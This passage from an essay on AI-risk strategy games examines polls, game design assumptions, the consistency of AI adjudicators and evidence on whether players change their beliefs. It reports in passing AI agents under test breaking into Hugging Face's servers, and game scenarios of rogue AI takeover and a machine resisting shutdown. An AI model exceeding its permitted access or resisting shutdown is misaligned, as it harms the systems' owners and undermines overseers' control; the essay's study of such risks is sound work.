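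The penalty punishes only recklessness, but even a very careful laboratory can put people out of work. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He worried most about losing his job and imagined self-driving trucks running day and night. A better safety test wouldn't reassure him. If players lose support no matter how careful they are, that loss gives them no reason to choose caution.

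The mini-game also makes one-sided restraint look more dangerous than it has to be, because it offers only two speeds. Suppose a law forces one laboratory to be cautious, and its rival can choose a middle speed that adds 3 percentage points of risk instead of 10. The rival still wins, and with a total risk of 5% it now expects 95 points, so it has no reason to be bold. This works only if the rival believes the law will last. If it expects the next election to overturn the law, it has a reason to keep hurrying.

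### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give designers some idea of how large a penalty to set. A survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

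The figures were similar earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports 63% for February 2026, but 16% of respondents said they weren't sure, so the two polls can't show whether opinion changed.

Opinion on beating China is more divided. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half the people in the Associated Press poll called competing with China highly important. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54% to 34%. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broader support for staying ahead.

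The polls closest to the mini-game ask people to choose between safety and the lead:

- In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- In April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
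- In September 2026, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes these results from a Politico poll.

Support for caution looks weaker in polls that state its drawbacks. The careful option in the first question, as Balara reports it, doesn't mention falling behind. But the pollsters also asked different groups at different times, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. A facilitator could test the effect of mentioning a rival by having a game's spectators vote on a pause before and after a speech about what the rival is doing. President Trump has used this argument against a slowdown, saying that China would gain an advantage.

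Public opinion also has to reach the people in charge. Few Americans in the Associated Press poll thought either major party was better at handling AI, though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. A voter who wants AI to slow down may not know whom to vote for, or may care more about something else. A designer who turned the 64% directly into lost votes would probably make voters too powerful.

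All these polls are American, and so are the elections in Intelligence Rising. A game with voters on only one side contains the one-sided penalty even if its designer didn't intend it. China's leaders have no national election to lose, but they may still fear unrest. Giving them a public that can strike or protest would let players test whether restraint can come from both sides.

### OpenAI's exercises

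In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe, including a much angrier public. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed less than that, telling Curi that teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and don't treat them as inevitable, but not mentioning a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Wilkins (2026) published a story later that day with a more definite headline, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, but relied on Curi's reporting for the exercises and so doesn't independently confirm them. Wilkins also cited a Wall Street Journal poll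 in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, which means many already wanted drastic action before any such disaster.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They also thought that Congress might not understand the technology well enough, that a sudden halt to building data centres could damage a fragile economy, and that nobody could recall the AI models people had already downloaded. A game could include these obstacles by making a late pause more expensive and less effective than an early one. Players who wait for the public to become angry would then learn that public anger isn't enough to stop AI.

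The companies' preparations focused mainly on educating members of Congress. They saw no chance of regulation passing at the time but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. In the mini-game, this means spending points beforehand to reduce the penalty. A laboratory that expects a penalty of 60 could choose caution, or spend points on a campaign that brings the penalty below 40 and stay bold. The second option may score higher if the campaign takes few points. Real companies may also lobby for rules they think would work, so a good game would let players give politicians either honest or self-serving advice, and the politicians would have to judge which it was.

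Curi doesn't report who, if anyone, plays the public in these exercises. If only employees take part, they have to guess what would anger people and what would calm them. Inviting some truck drivers, nurses and bank customers would be an easy way to check those guesses. It would also let the public take part and ask for something the company had not planned to offer.

### Hope and fear together

People can want AI's benefits and fear its risks at the same time. Most adults in the Associated Press poll thought it highly important to grow the economy as well as to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Most games that track public opinion are likely to use a single support score, because it is simple. If a cure adds 3 points to that score and an accident takes 3 away, the score ends where it began, even though the president will now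 infuriate patients by removing the AI and others by keeping it.

Separate scores for hope and fear would show this and would also change what players can do about it. Suppose the public is as afraid as before and still takes 60 points from a bold laboratory, but also takes 30 from a cautious one for holding back useful products. The net penalty for boldness is then 30, which is below the threshold of 40, so both laboratories are bold again and the risk returns to 20%.

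Players who see only the net figure may conclude that the public has stopped worrying and that they need to frighten it again. If they see both scores, they have another option, which is to provide benefits that don't require taking risks, such as getting existing medical AI into more hospitals. If that satisfies the people who felt deprived, the 30-point penalty for caution disappears, and caution is again the winning choice. Frightening people further would also work in the mini-game, but it is a worse habit for a government to learn.

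The case for two scores is weaker if most people lean firmly one way. In a February 2026 survey by Change Research, 70% of voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Among them, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive. But the question asked for an overall judgement, so the answers can't show how many people felt both hope and fear. A single poll also can't show whether hope and fear rise together over time.

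A designer should therefore allow hope and fear to rise together but not require it. If every advance in AI raised both by the same amount, players would learn that nothing they do affects the balance between them. The effects could instead depend on the product and on what people know about it. A medical system might raise hope by 2 and fear by 1, while automated propaganda would change neither until a reporter exposed it.

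## How much of the lesson the designer puts in

A designer who lets a medical AI raise hope by 2 points and fear by 1 has no experiment to take those numbers from. The designer picks them, and the players then act in a world where they are true. The same goes for a 5% chance of catastrophe or a limit of 800. This leads to an objection that applies to every game about AI risk:

1. The rules of a game contain its designer's assumptions about the world.
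2. Players reach the ending through their own choices, so it feels like something they have found out.
3. Players may therefore mistake the designer's opinion for evidence.

If the objection is right, people who leave an AI exercise more worried have mostly learned what its designer thinks, and in a form that is hard to question. Someone reading an essay on AI risk can see each claim and ask for the reasons, but a player who has just lost to a rogue AI is more likely to think about what they should have done differently.

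### Procedural rhetoric

In *Persuasive Games* (2007), the game scholar Ian Bogost used the name "procedural rhetoric" for persuasion through rules and interaction instead of words or pictures. One of his examples is a satirical browser game by the Italian group Molleindustria, in which the player runs McDonald's. Players who want to stay in profit end up clearing rainforest and bribing officials. They work out for themselves that honesty loses money, but it loses money because Molleindustria set the costs that way. They can't learn from playing whether the real company faces similar costs.

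In 1994 the sociologist Paul Starr worried that players of *SimCity* (1989), who act as mayor of a growing city, would absorb assumptions in the program that they couldn't inspect. The game drew on *Urban Dynamics*, a disputed computer model of cities by the engineer Jay Forrester. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, described a tenth-grade student whose rules for success included "Raising taxes always leads to riots". Turkle thought the student couldn't tell a rule of the program from a fact about cities. Another programmer might have let higher taxes pay for services that kept people content. But this is one anecdote, and the rule is a reasonable tip for playing *SimCity*, so the story is weak evidence of what the student thought about real taxes.

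Designers can also teach things they never meant to, through details such as a unit's attack strength. A reader of Duck of Minerva's *Sid Meier's Clash of Civilizations* (2023) remembered racing to discover mathematics in *Civilization II* to build catapults, whose attack strength of 6 far exceeded that of other early units. The reader came to see the series as an accidental simulation of neorealism, the theory that states must look after their own security because no higher authority protects them. An AI-game designer who makes cyberattacks require few resources to keep the game lively may similarly convince players that attack beats defence.

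### Ending the world by decree

A critic raised this objection to a proposed mini-game much like the one with two laboratories. A human player and three computer-controlled companies would each decide how much risk to take with AI. Taking more risk than the others would earn a higher score, provided the world survived. The critic said that if the aim is to teach people why optimism about AI is dangerous, a rule that unaligned AI ends the world assumes what the game was supposed to show. The proposer agreed that the game couldn't establish the danger, but said it could still explain why companies struggle to coordinate to reduce that danger.

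That is a good answer, but the two-laboratory game shows its limits. If the designer divides all the risks by ten, a cautious laboratory adds 0.2 percentage points and a bold one adds 1. Boldness still scores higher whatever the rival does, so the laboratories still race. But the total risk when both are bold is 2% instead of 20%, and each can expect 49 points, slightly less than the 49.8 it would get if both were cautious. The players' discovery that rivals hurry holds at either level of risk, but how much harm the hurry does depends almost entirely on a number the designer chose. A facilitator who ends the session with "so you see how racing leads to disaster" is treating the designer's choice as something the players discovered.

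The games researcher Michael Cook raised a related objection to the *Civilization V* modification. Avin had said that games are "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience". Cook's essay *Scientific Victory*, which *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018) quotes at length, argued that they are not always. Cook pointed out that the rogue AI always takes over unless players build safety laboratories, which Cook assumed were modelled on CSER. Because the modification carried Cambridge's name, Cook thought people might take its messages much more seriously than those of a hobbyist's project.

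Cook overstates the danger in saying that any experimentation with AI in the game leads to the destruction of civilisation, since players can slow the risk counter and can win by creating a superintelligence. But neglecting safety is always eventually fatal in the modification. A player who expects alignment to be easy therefore can't explore what would happen if that were true, and will lose if they act on that belief.

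The point about Cambridge's name matters even more for exercises aimed at officials. Players would probably assume that an amateur modder chose a limit of 800 to make the game work, but if the same limit came from a research centre on existential risk, they might suppose that somebody had calculated it. Players should also know that the people at CSER who recommend safety research do it for a living, though this doesn't make the game's safety laboratories a bad idea.

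Readers who discussed Cook's essay found assumptions in *Civilization* that predate CSER's mod. Every society in the game climbs the same technology tree, and none can lose a technology, however many of its cities are bombed. One reader traced this to a 19th-century belief that all peoples pass through the same stages on the way to modern life. In a game about AI, if the tree includes superintelligence, the designer has already decided that it is possible and which discoveries lead to it. Intelligence Rising also has such a tree, and no branch of it allows for Gary Marcus's view that language models are a dead end.

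### When the findings repeat the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the makers of Intelligence Rising, acknowledge that its facilitators, as co-designers, were "pushing narratives in particular directions". The facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new colleagues through their own professional networks.

A more specific problem is that some of the study's findings closely match its rules.

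| What the designers or facilitators built in | What the facilitators saw |
|---|---|
| Unless governments act early, companies race ahead and cause problems that governments must deal with | In most games, companies outpaced governments |
| An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass an extra check, for opposition in Congress or the courts | Full nationalisation was easier in China |
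| A dice roll usually decides whether the finished AI is safe, even when a treaty is in force | In nearly all games, humanity's survival came down to dice |

The games add little support for these findings, because almost any players would have produced the same results under these rules. The findings may well still be true of the real world, where an American president who tried to nationalise Microsoft would surely meet opposition. The study provides stronger evidence where the players had a real choice. For example, nobody told the Chinese government and company teams to sit together, and facilitators offered nearly every team with a finished AI the chance to wait.

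As they ran the game, the facilitators became much more worried about an AI race, and especially about a direct military conflict over AI. The players' decisions gave them new information, so they weren't simply confirming their own assumptions. But the players made those decisions under incentives that the facilitators had largely written. If the people who wrote the rules can come away more worried, newcomers will find it at least as hard to tell which parts of the outcome came from the players and which came from the rules.

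Players did resist some of what they encountered, and often objected to a future in which one company grew rich enough to control everything. The study discusses this objection as a common misconception, and mentions the East India Company as a precedent the players might have overlooked. It also acknowledges that the players may have been judging markets realistically. That possibility deserves more attention than the study gives it, because players who reject part of a model are the best available check on that model.

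### The chosen pace of progress

When the designers built the first structured version in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to conclude that AI might advance sooner than they expected. The faster pace was also practical, because the world's politics would still look familiar at the end of the game. The designers didn't intend to persuade anyone that the timetable was accurate, but to their "chagrin", real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their estimates.

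The accuracy of the game's pace does little to support the game as a whole. The designers chose the pace for its effect on players, so its accuracy shows mainly that their real forecasts were too slow. The comparison also covers only the years up to 2024. Each turn stands for about two years, so only about the first two turns can be checked against real events, and the game's wars and catastrophes come in the last ones.

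A correct timetable is also little evidence of how people will behave. Two versions of the game could have identical technology but differ in whether the bloc that falls behind attacks the leader or bargains. Both would fit the years to 2024 equally well, so someone who thought them equally plausible in 2020 should still think so. The accurate pace is some evidence for outcomes that depend directly on speed. For example, a government that needs four years to write a law will be further behind if AI moves quickly.

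The same model was wrong about who would build the technology. Its companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the facilitators acknowledge that small start-ups have led the most innovative work. Start-ups enter the game only as outside shocks, and firms that release their models openly, such as Mistral, are also hard to represent. The designers chose Microsoft mainly for its investment in OpenAI and assumed the partnership would last. Having too few competitors may make the game too hopeful, since extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

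The designers tried other kinds of team in the early free-form games. Teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few options and rarely affected the ending, which the designers give as a reason for limiting the number of teams. But in a free-form game, the facilitator decides how much a team's actions can achieve.

### How much depends on the referee

Wargamers have argued about this power for two centuries. Prussian umpires in the 1820s settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many used their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow. Stephen Downes-Martin, who has written on why wargames fail, calls the adjudicator the "dominant player" and recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour the same way as everyone else's. Epstein (2026) did something like this with AI adjudicators in *Thumb on the scale*.

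The test used an exercise based on a real break-in in July 2026, when AI agents taking a test for OpenAI got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, acted over six turns of one month each. A script supplied their actions, so nobody could react to a ruling. The nine games had 42 actions each, or 378 in all, and every action came with a claimed chance of success and a list of pros and cons. Epstein kept every roll of the 20-sided die the same and changed only how the adjudicator set the number needed to succeed.

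In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook required 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set the numbers, it required 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

Epstein then had two AI judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5, rule on all the actions again to see how often they contradicted themselves.

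| Who set the number | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|
| The rulebook | none |
| An AI judge adjusting the rulebook's number | 3% (Opus), 6% (Gemini) |
| An AI judge with a free hand | 16% (Opus), 14% (Gemini) |

When a judge could decide outcomes freely, running the same judge twice changed about one outcome in seven. Replacing Opus with Gemini as the judge, under the same method, changed 17.5% of outcomes, only slightly more.

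These changes can be almost invisible in the totals. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. A host who checked only whether the panel was too generous would have missed the reversals.

Some of the exercise's conclusions also changed. A new generation of agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games under the rulebook, and in all nine under the panel. This result rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games changed every time a judge ran again. Another result, the adoption of a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run, and only one repeat lowered the number, to eight. Epstein therefore recommends publishing how many rulings each conclusion rests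 on. The ending of an Intelligence Rising game may rest on a single ruling, the safety roll, whose odds the facilitator judges.

None of this shows which adjudicator is best, because the exercise has no correct rulings to compare theirs with. The rulebook never contradicts itself, but it is also biased, because it adds a point to the roll for each pro beyond the number of cons, up to three. Each point normally raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, so a player who claims a 60% chance and lists two more pros than cons really gets 70%. Together with adjustments for resources, these points raised the average chance of success from a claimed 58.5% to 74.3%. Epstein had no human adjudicators to compare with the AI ones, so we don't know whether a human facilitator who knows the whole game would be more consistent. Epstein also works with the Long Game Project, which produced the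 exercise.

When an AI referees or plays a game, the wording of its instructions becomes part of the rules. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested language models in a strategy game and presented their strategies as discovered in play, but it acknowledges that two phrases in the original instructions may have encouraged the scouting and tank-building it observed. The published instructions omit those phrases, but the results come from the version that had them. Language matters too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A designer who lets a model adjudicate may have biased the game without knowing in which direction.

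Going back to fixed calculations wouldn't remove the problem. In War on the Rocks, members of the US Naval War College argue that more precise rulings rarely make a wargame better and that algorithmic ones don't make it more valid. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites Emery's finding that computer-assisted wargames could lead to more rational play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

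### Letting players argue with the model

Teaching people about an event that hasn't happened requires assuming something about how it would go. A lecture on AI risk does this, and so does a lecture on why there is nothing to fear. Anyone who rejects games because of their assumptions therefore has to say what should replace them. The advantage of a game is that the designer has to turn its assumptions into rules, which people can change to see what happens.

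Some players revise a game's assumptions for fun. *Modding the History of Science* examines online discussions among people who modify *Civilization III*. They rebuild the way science works in the game rather than accept its technology tree as given. They value historical authenticity and nuance, and settle their differences politely. But they are enthusiasts with plenty of free time, so an official at a half-day exercise will need more help to question a game's assumptions.

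The easiest way to help players is to publish the rules. Anyone who reads Epstein's formula can find the reward for listing pros, but players can't see how a facilitator reaches a ruling. Detailed rules take time to learn, though. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College had mixed results with strictly regulated teaching games, and rules can crowd out the learning they are meant to support. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried a simpler exercise that used language models to speed up rulings, but this hides the reasoning again. A reasonable compromise would be one page listing the assumptions that most affect the ending, such as the pace of progress and the odds that an untested AI is safe.

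Players could also set some of the game's assumptions. Before the game, each could write down the chance that a superhuman AI built without special precautions would cause a catastrophe. The facilitator would draw one answer at random and use it without revealing it. Players could then no longer blame the designer for the level of danger, although a worried group would still set it high. Changing the numbers isn't enough if players dispute the model's structure, so the technology tree could also include promising branches that sometimes lead nowhere.

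Repeated play helps only if the settings change. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system that can play an open-ended game many times to show a range of outcomes. But a thousand runs from the same starting point measure the luck in the game and don't test its assumptions. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a crisis game that begins with China fully mobilised and committed to war, and American forces out of position. China always wins, and repeating the game would only make the result look more reliable. A live group with one afternoon could play the last two turns twice, once with the runner-up's independence guaranteed and once without. If the runner-up attacked both times, the players would have more reason to think that fear of losing independence wasn't the cause.

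Two facilitators who disagree about AI would expose assumptions that nobody had thought to write down. One might expect superintelligence soon, and the other might share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Both could rule privately on each important action and explain their reasoning whenever they differed. AI judges are currently a poor substitute. Epstein's panel of four AI judges was no more likely to reverse the rulebook when its members were far apart than when they were moderately close. None of them said they were unsure in any of 1,511 rulings, though they had that option. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising regularly swapped notes, so their agreement isn't independent. They would like other teams to develop and run similar games for comparison.

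Players can criticize any game's rules in the debrief. A facilitator can ask each player which single rule change would have led to a different ending, then replay a turn to test the most popular answer. Newcomers will struggle to notice what the game leaves out, so the facilitator should raise the strongest criticisms, including awkward ones such as the absence of start-ups.

Turkle observed that some people surrender to a simulation and others reject it altogether, and hoped for a third group who would use it to learn to question assumptions. Players who hear only that a game's rules are arbitrary may reject all of it, including the parts with good evidence behind them. The facilitator can reduce that risk by sorting the assumptions by how well supported they are. In Intelligence Rising, the importance of computing power is well established, the route from language models to radically transformative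 AI is disputed, and the limit of two policy actions per turn is mostly there to make players choose.

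## Whether players of AI games change their minds

A game's assumptions matter outside the game only if players still hold them afterwards, and hardly anyone has measured whether they do. For games about advanced AI, almost all the evidence is facilitators' impressions and players' own accounts, which often leave unclear what changed.

### What could change

A session can change a player in at least six ways, and any of them can happen without the rest.

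| What changes | A question that would show it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | How could somebody steal an AI model? |
| Estimated probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that estimate? |
| Sense of urgency | Does your organisation need to act this year? |
| Policy preference | Should the law require outside testing of new models? |
| Behaviour | What have you done about AI risk in the past three months? |

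An official might learn how thieves steal AI models and order a security review without changing their estimate of extinction risk, while another might double their estimate and do nothing. Only the first three rows are belief updates, meaning measured changes in what a player thinks is true or likely. Enjoying the game or feeling that one has learned a lot doesn't count as any of the six rows.

Players who change their minds can also become less accurate. If a perfectly informed forecaster would put the danger at 10%, a player who moves from 20% to 30% has become less accurate, though the same move would be an improvement if the forecaster's figure were 50%. Weather forecasters can check their accuracy by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, because human extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody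 to make the comparison.

Hosts can still check whether a player's forecasts are consistent. For example, a player who gives superhuman AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 can't consistently give a takeover by superhuman AI a 50% chance by the same year, because the AI would have to arrive first. Hosts could also ask questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether a laboratory will report the theft of a model, and score the answers later. Bad scores would be a reason to trust a player's forecast about extinction less, though good scores wouldn't prove it right.

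Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress fast, and that pace turned out to be fairly realistic up to 2024. The game probably led some early players to expect faster progress, which accidentally made their expectations more accurate.

### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Suppose players' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 20% before a game to 30% after it, while a similar group's estimate rises from 20% to 29% after a lecture. The host could truthfully report that players' estimates rose by half, but the game's advantage over the lecture is one percentage point. Few organisations would give up an afternoon for that extra point, because a lecture takes an hour and can reach a hall full of people.

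A one-point advantage would also be hard to distinguish from chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to detect it reliably. They would need about 35 in each group to detect a ten-point advantage.

A short explanation may be an even quicker alternative to a game than a lecture. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which short explanations of AI risk increased concern and support for regulation among 100 participants. The post argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, so someone with less stake in the result should repeat the study. But if a few minutes of explanation can change people's minds, a game needs to have benefits that justify the extra four hours it takes.

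People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe are probably more easily persuaded than people who don't. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 employees sign up and raise their estimates of the risk by 15 points, while the other 80 would have raised theirs by 1 if they had played. A session for the whole office would then raise the average by only about 4 points. Players may also want to please a facilitator who has spent the afternoon with them and clearly cares about the subject. Anonymous forms reduce that pressure, but players can still guess which answer the organisers hope for.

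A survey given right after a game records what players think at the end of an exciting day. A survey three months later would show which changes lasted, but the news may also have changed players' minds by then. In a project on why people disagree about existential risk from AI, six of the worried participants became less worried along the way. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. If those participants had played a game at the start of the project, a researcher without a comparison group might have concluded that the game reassured them.

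### What the facilitators report

The makers of Intelligence Rising report that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which wasn't obvious to them when they began. In their experience, the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI in workplaces where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. Many players also became humbler about planning after seeing other teams wreck their strategies, and some came to appreciate how much cybersecurity and computing power matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as facilitators' impressions, formed by talking to players during and just after games. They don't say how many players changed their beliefs, or by how much.

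Some of what the facilitators saw could have happened without players changing their minds. In the first turns, players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophes. But the AI in the game becomes more dangerous every turn, so players would have had to discuss different risks even if their opinions stayed the same. In almost every game, at least one team also began to promote AI safety, sometimes midway through. The facilitators think some players may have begun to recognise the risks, but they also mention players' existing opinions and cynical attempts to gain soft power as possible explanations.

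Better data should exist, since players fill in surveys before and after the exercise, according to CSER. Its undated page says that papers based on these and other observations "will be published shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also promised a separate study of players by Mani and colleagues, based on surveys and interviews. Lara Mani is a sensible person to lead it, since she researches which ways of communicating catastrophic risks work, including role-playing games (University of Cambridge, *Dr Lara Mani*). As of December 2026, the study does not appear to be out.

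In the first paper on the game, from 2020, Avin and colleagues reported that satisfaction appeared high, that most players wanted to play again and that many wanted to read more about the subject. Wanting to read more is a small step towards changed behaviour, if people then do the reading, but the other findings are about enjoyment, so the paper doesn't fill the gap in the evidence.

### What players say they learned

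Players' accounts describe one online game of Intelligence Rising in which the American team led both governments and both companies to agree to stop nearly all work on more capable AI. Later, China's hacking power frightened the Americans into ignoring a forbidden project at Alphabet. This let Alphabet start building artificial general intelligence, and China attacked its headquarters and ended up ruling the world.

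One of the American players had used up the team's actions for that turn and spent its last two minutes frozen. This player left with a new, gut-level sense that a few minutes of confusion could end the world, and was disturbed by how easily they had given up on cooperation. The lesson was vivid, but it depended heavily on the session's timetable and the limit of two actions per turn.

Two other players of the same game drew very different lessons. The person playing China concluded that leaders who hide their intentions and build up power in secret can beat leaders who are open and mean well. The person playing Alphabet decided that their biggest mistake was doing the forbidden research openly, instead of in secret or after winning support for it. Researchers who asked players only whether they had learned something would have counted all three as successes.

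The American player also realised during the game that another team winning was better than everyone losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. Players' moves are therefore an unreliable guide to what they believe, even when they have just changed their minds.

Nobody knows how long a game needs to be. The player who compared The Endgame with a much longer AI Futures exercise thought they had perhaps learned about as much from The Endgame. But Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had worked hard on a shorter Intelligence Rising and "it just doesn't work", although there is an abbreviated version that takes about three hours. The two statements are about different games, and neither is backed by measurements. If the player did the longer exercise first, what they learned from it may also have helped them get more out of The Endgame.

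Thirty students, teachers and other staff played the Amsterdam megagame for three hours. *Age of Intelligence*, a post from Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, reports that one interviewee found it easy to set morals aside when there were material goals to reach. Players also spoke of "chaos", which the organisers think helps make the game meaningful. The post summarises the interviewee's remark in one sentence, which is too little to tell whether they learned something about themselves, about real companies, or only about winning this game. The university left the question of how players' understanding of AI ethics had changed for a later post.

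In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a three-hour wargame about artificial general intelligence and animal welfare. They played governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, funders and campaigners. The organisers had adapted the AI 2027 exercise and set their version in 2029. Afterwards the organisers asked participants for candid reflections and published a selection, partly paraphrased, but no before-and-after figures. One participant came away thinking that the time left to influence the future for animals was quickly running out, because ordinary campaigning had no time to work in the game. Another pointed out that two versions of the game had ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare forgotten.

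Both versions came from the same original, so their matching endings are weak evidence about the real future. The organisers say the outcomes aren't predictions, but they also recommend that the movement build relationships with AI companies, which had helped in the game. One admiring reader of the write-up, who doesn't seem to have played, was struck that governments might brand animal advocates as terrorists, a danger they had never considered. Playing may therefore not have been necessary to learn about that danger.

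In *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), Fathom, which organised another exercise, reports that people who role-played talks on AI between the United States and China "discovered" that moments of American technological advantage may be the best time for diplomacy. The person whose two AI 2027 sessions ended in opposite ways reached a similar conclusion. But "discovered" may be too strong, because some of the workshop players may already have believed this when they arrived.

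### An hour at Harvard

The best figures on how a single event changes people's estimates of AI risk come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superhuman AI. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, followed by about 13 minutes of audience questions.

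Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. In each, they picked one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, with each range counted as its midpoint.

The change in the median makes the effect sound bigger than it was. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, and it can jump 20 points if one person's answer moves from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, the probability of at least 29 increases would have been about 1 in 17,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but some people may have raised their answers out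 of politeness towards the speaker.

The change depended on how much people already knew. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much people had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
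| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from only two people. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and did so only after the event, which might have changed how expert they felt. Still, the groups began with similar estimates, and by the end the people who rated themselves least familiar tended to be the most worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard all the arguments before.

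Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report more concern. They also had no comparison group and no later survey. The audience was unusually worried from the start, with a median of 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question did not assume that companies would carry on unimpeded.

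None of this shows that games change beliefs, but it does provide a benchmark for them. An Intelligence Rising session that raised a similar audience's mean estimate by 6 points would only have matched an hour's talk. A game might still do better at things the Harvard survey didn't measure, such as helping players understand why a rival government acts as it does. A similar study of games would need little equipment, since people at Harvard answered a handful of questions on their phones. Eight sessions of 12 players would provide 96 people, more than the 89 at Harvard.

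A study of a game would need a different question, though. Suppose a player thinks AI has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies carry on unimpeded and a 10% chance if governments step in, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%. If the game persuades them that governments will step in 80% of the time, that estimate falls to 22%, but their answer to Kestin and Soares's Harvard question stays at 70% because the question assumes companies carry on unimpeded. The question would therefore miss the change most relevant to a game about presidents and treaties.

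### Who comes to play

At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Players also tended to be young, well educated and well off. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game's slide deck, tells players they were invited because of their "unique background" in developing or regulating AI. *AGI development role playing game* says players should already have a basic understanding of the risks.

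If games work at all like the Harvard talk, these are the people least likely to change their estimates. A session with the same effects as the talk would raise the average estimate by 12 points among people who had heard a little about AI risk, and by 3 among people who had heard a great deal. A host could therefore get a more impressive result just by inviting people who had heard less about the subject. Likewise, a disappointing result among specialists would be weak evidence of how the game would affect a transport minister.

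However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had had limited exposure to ideas from safety research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The less familiar group would have more to learn from a game about a machine that resists being switched off.

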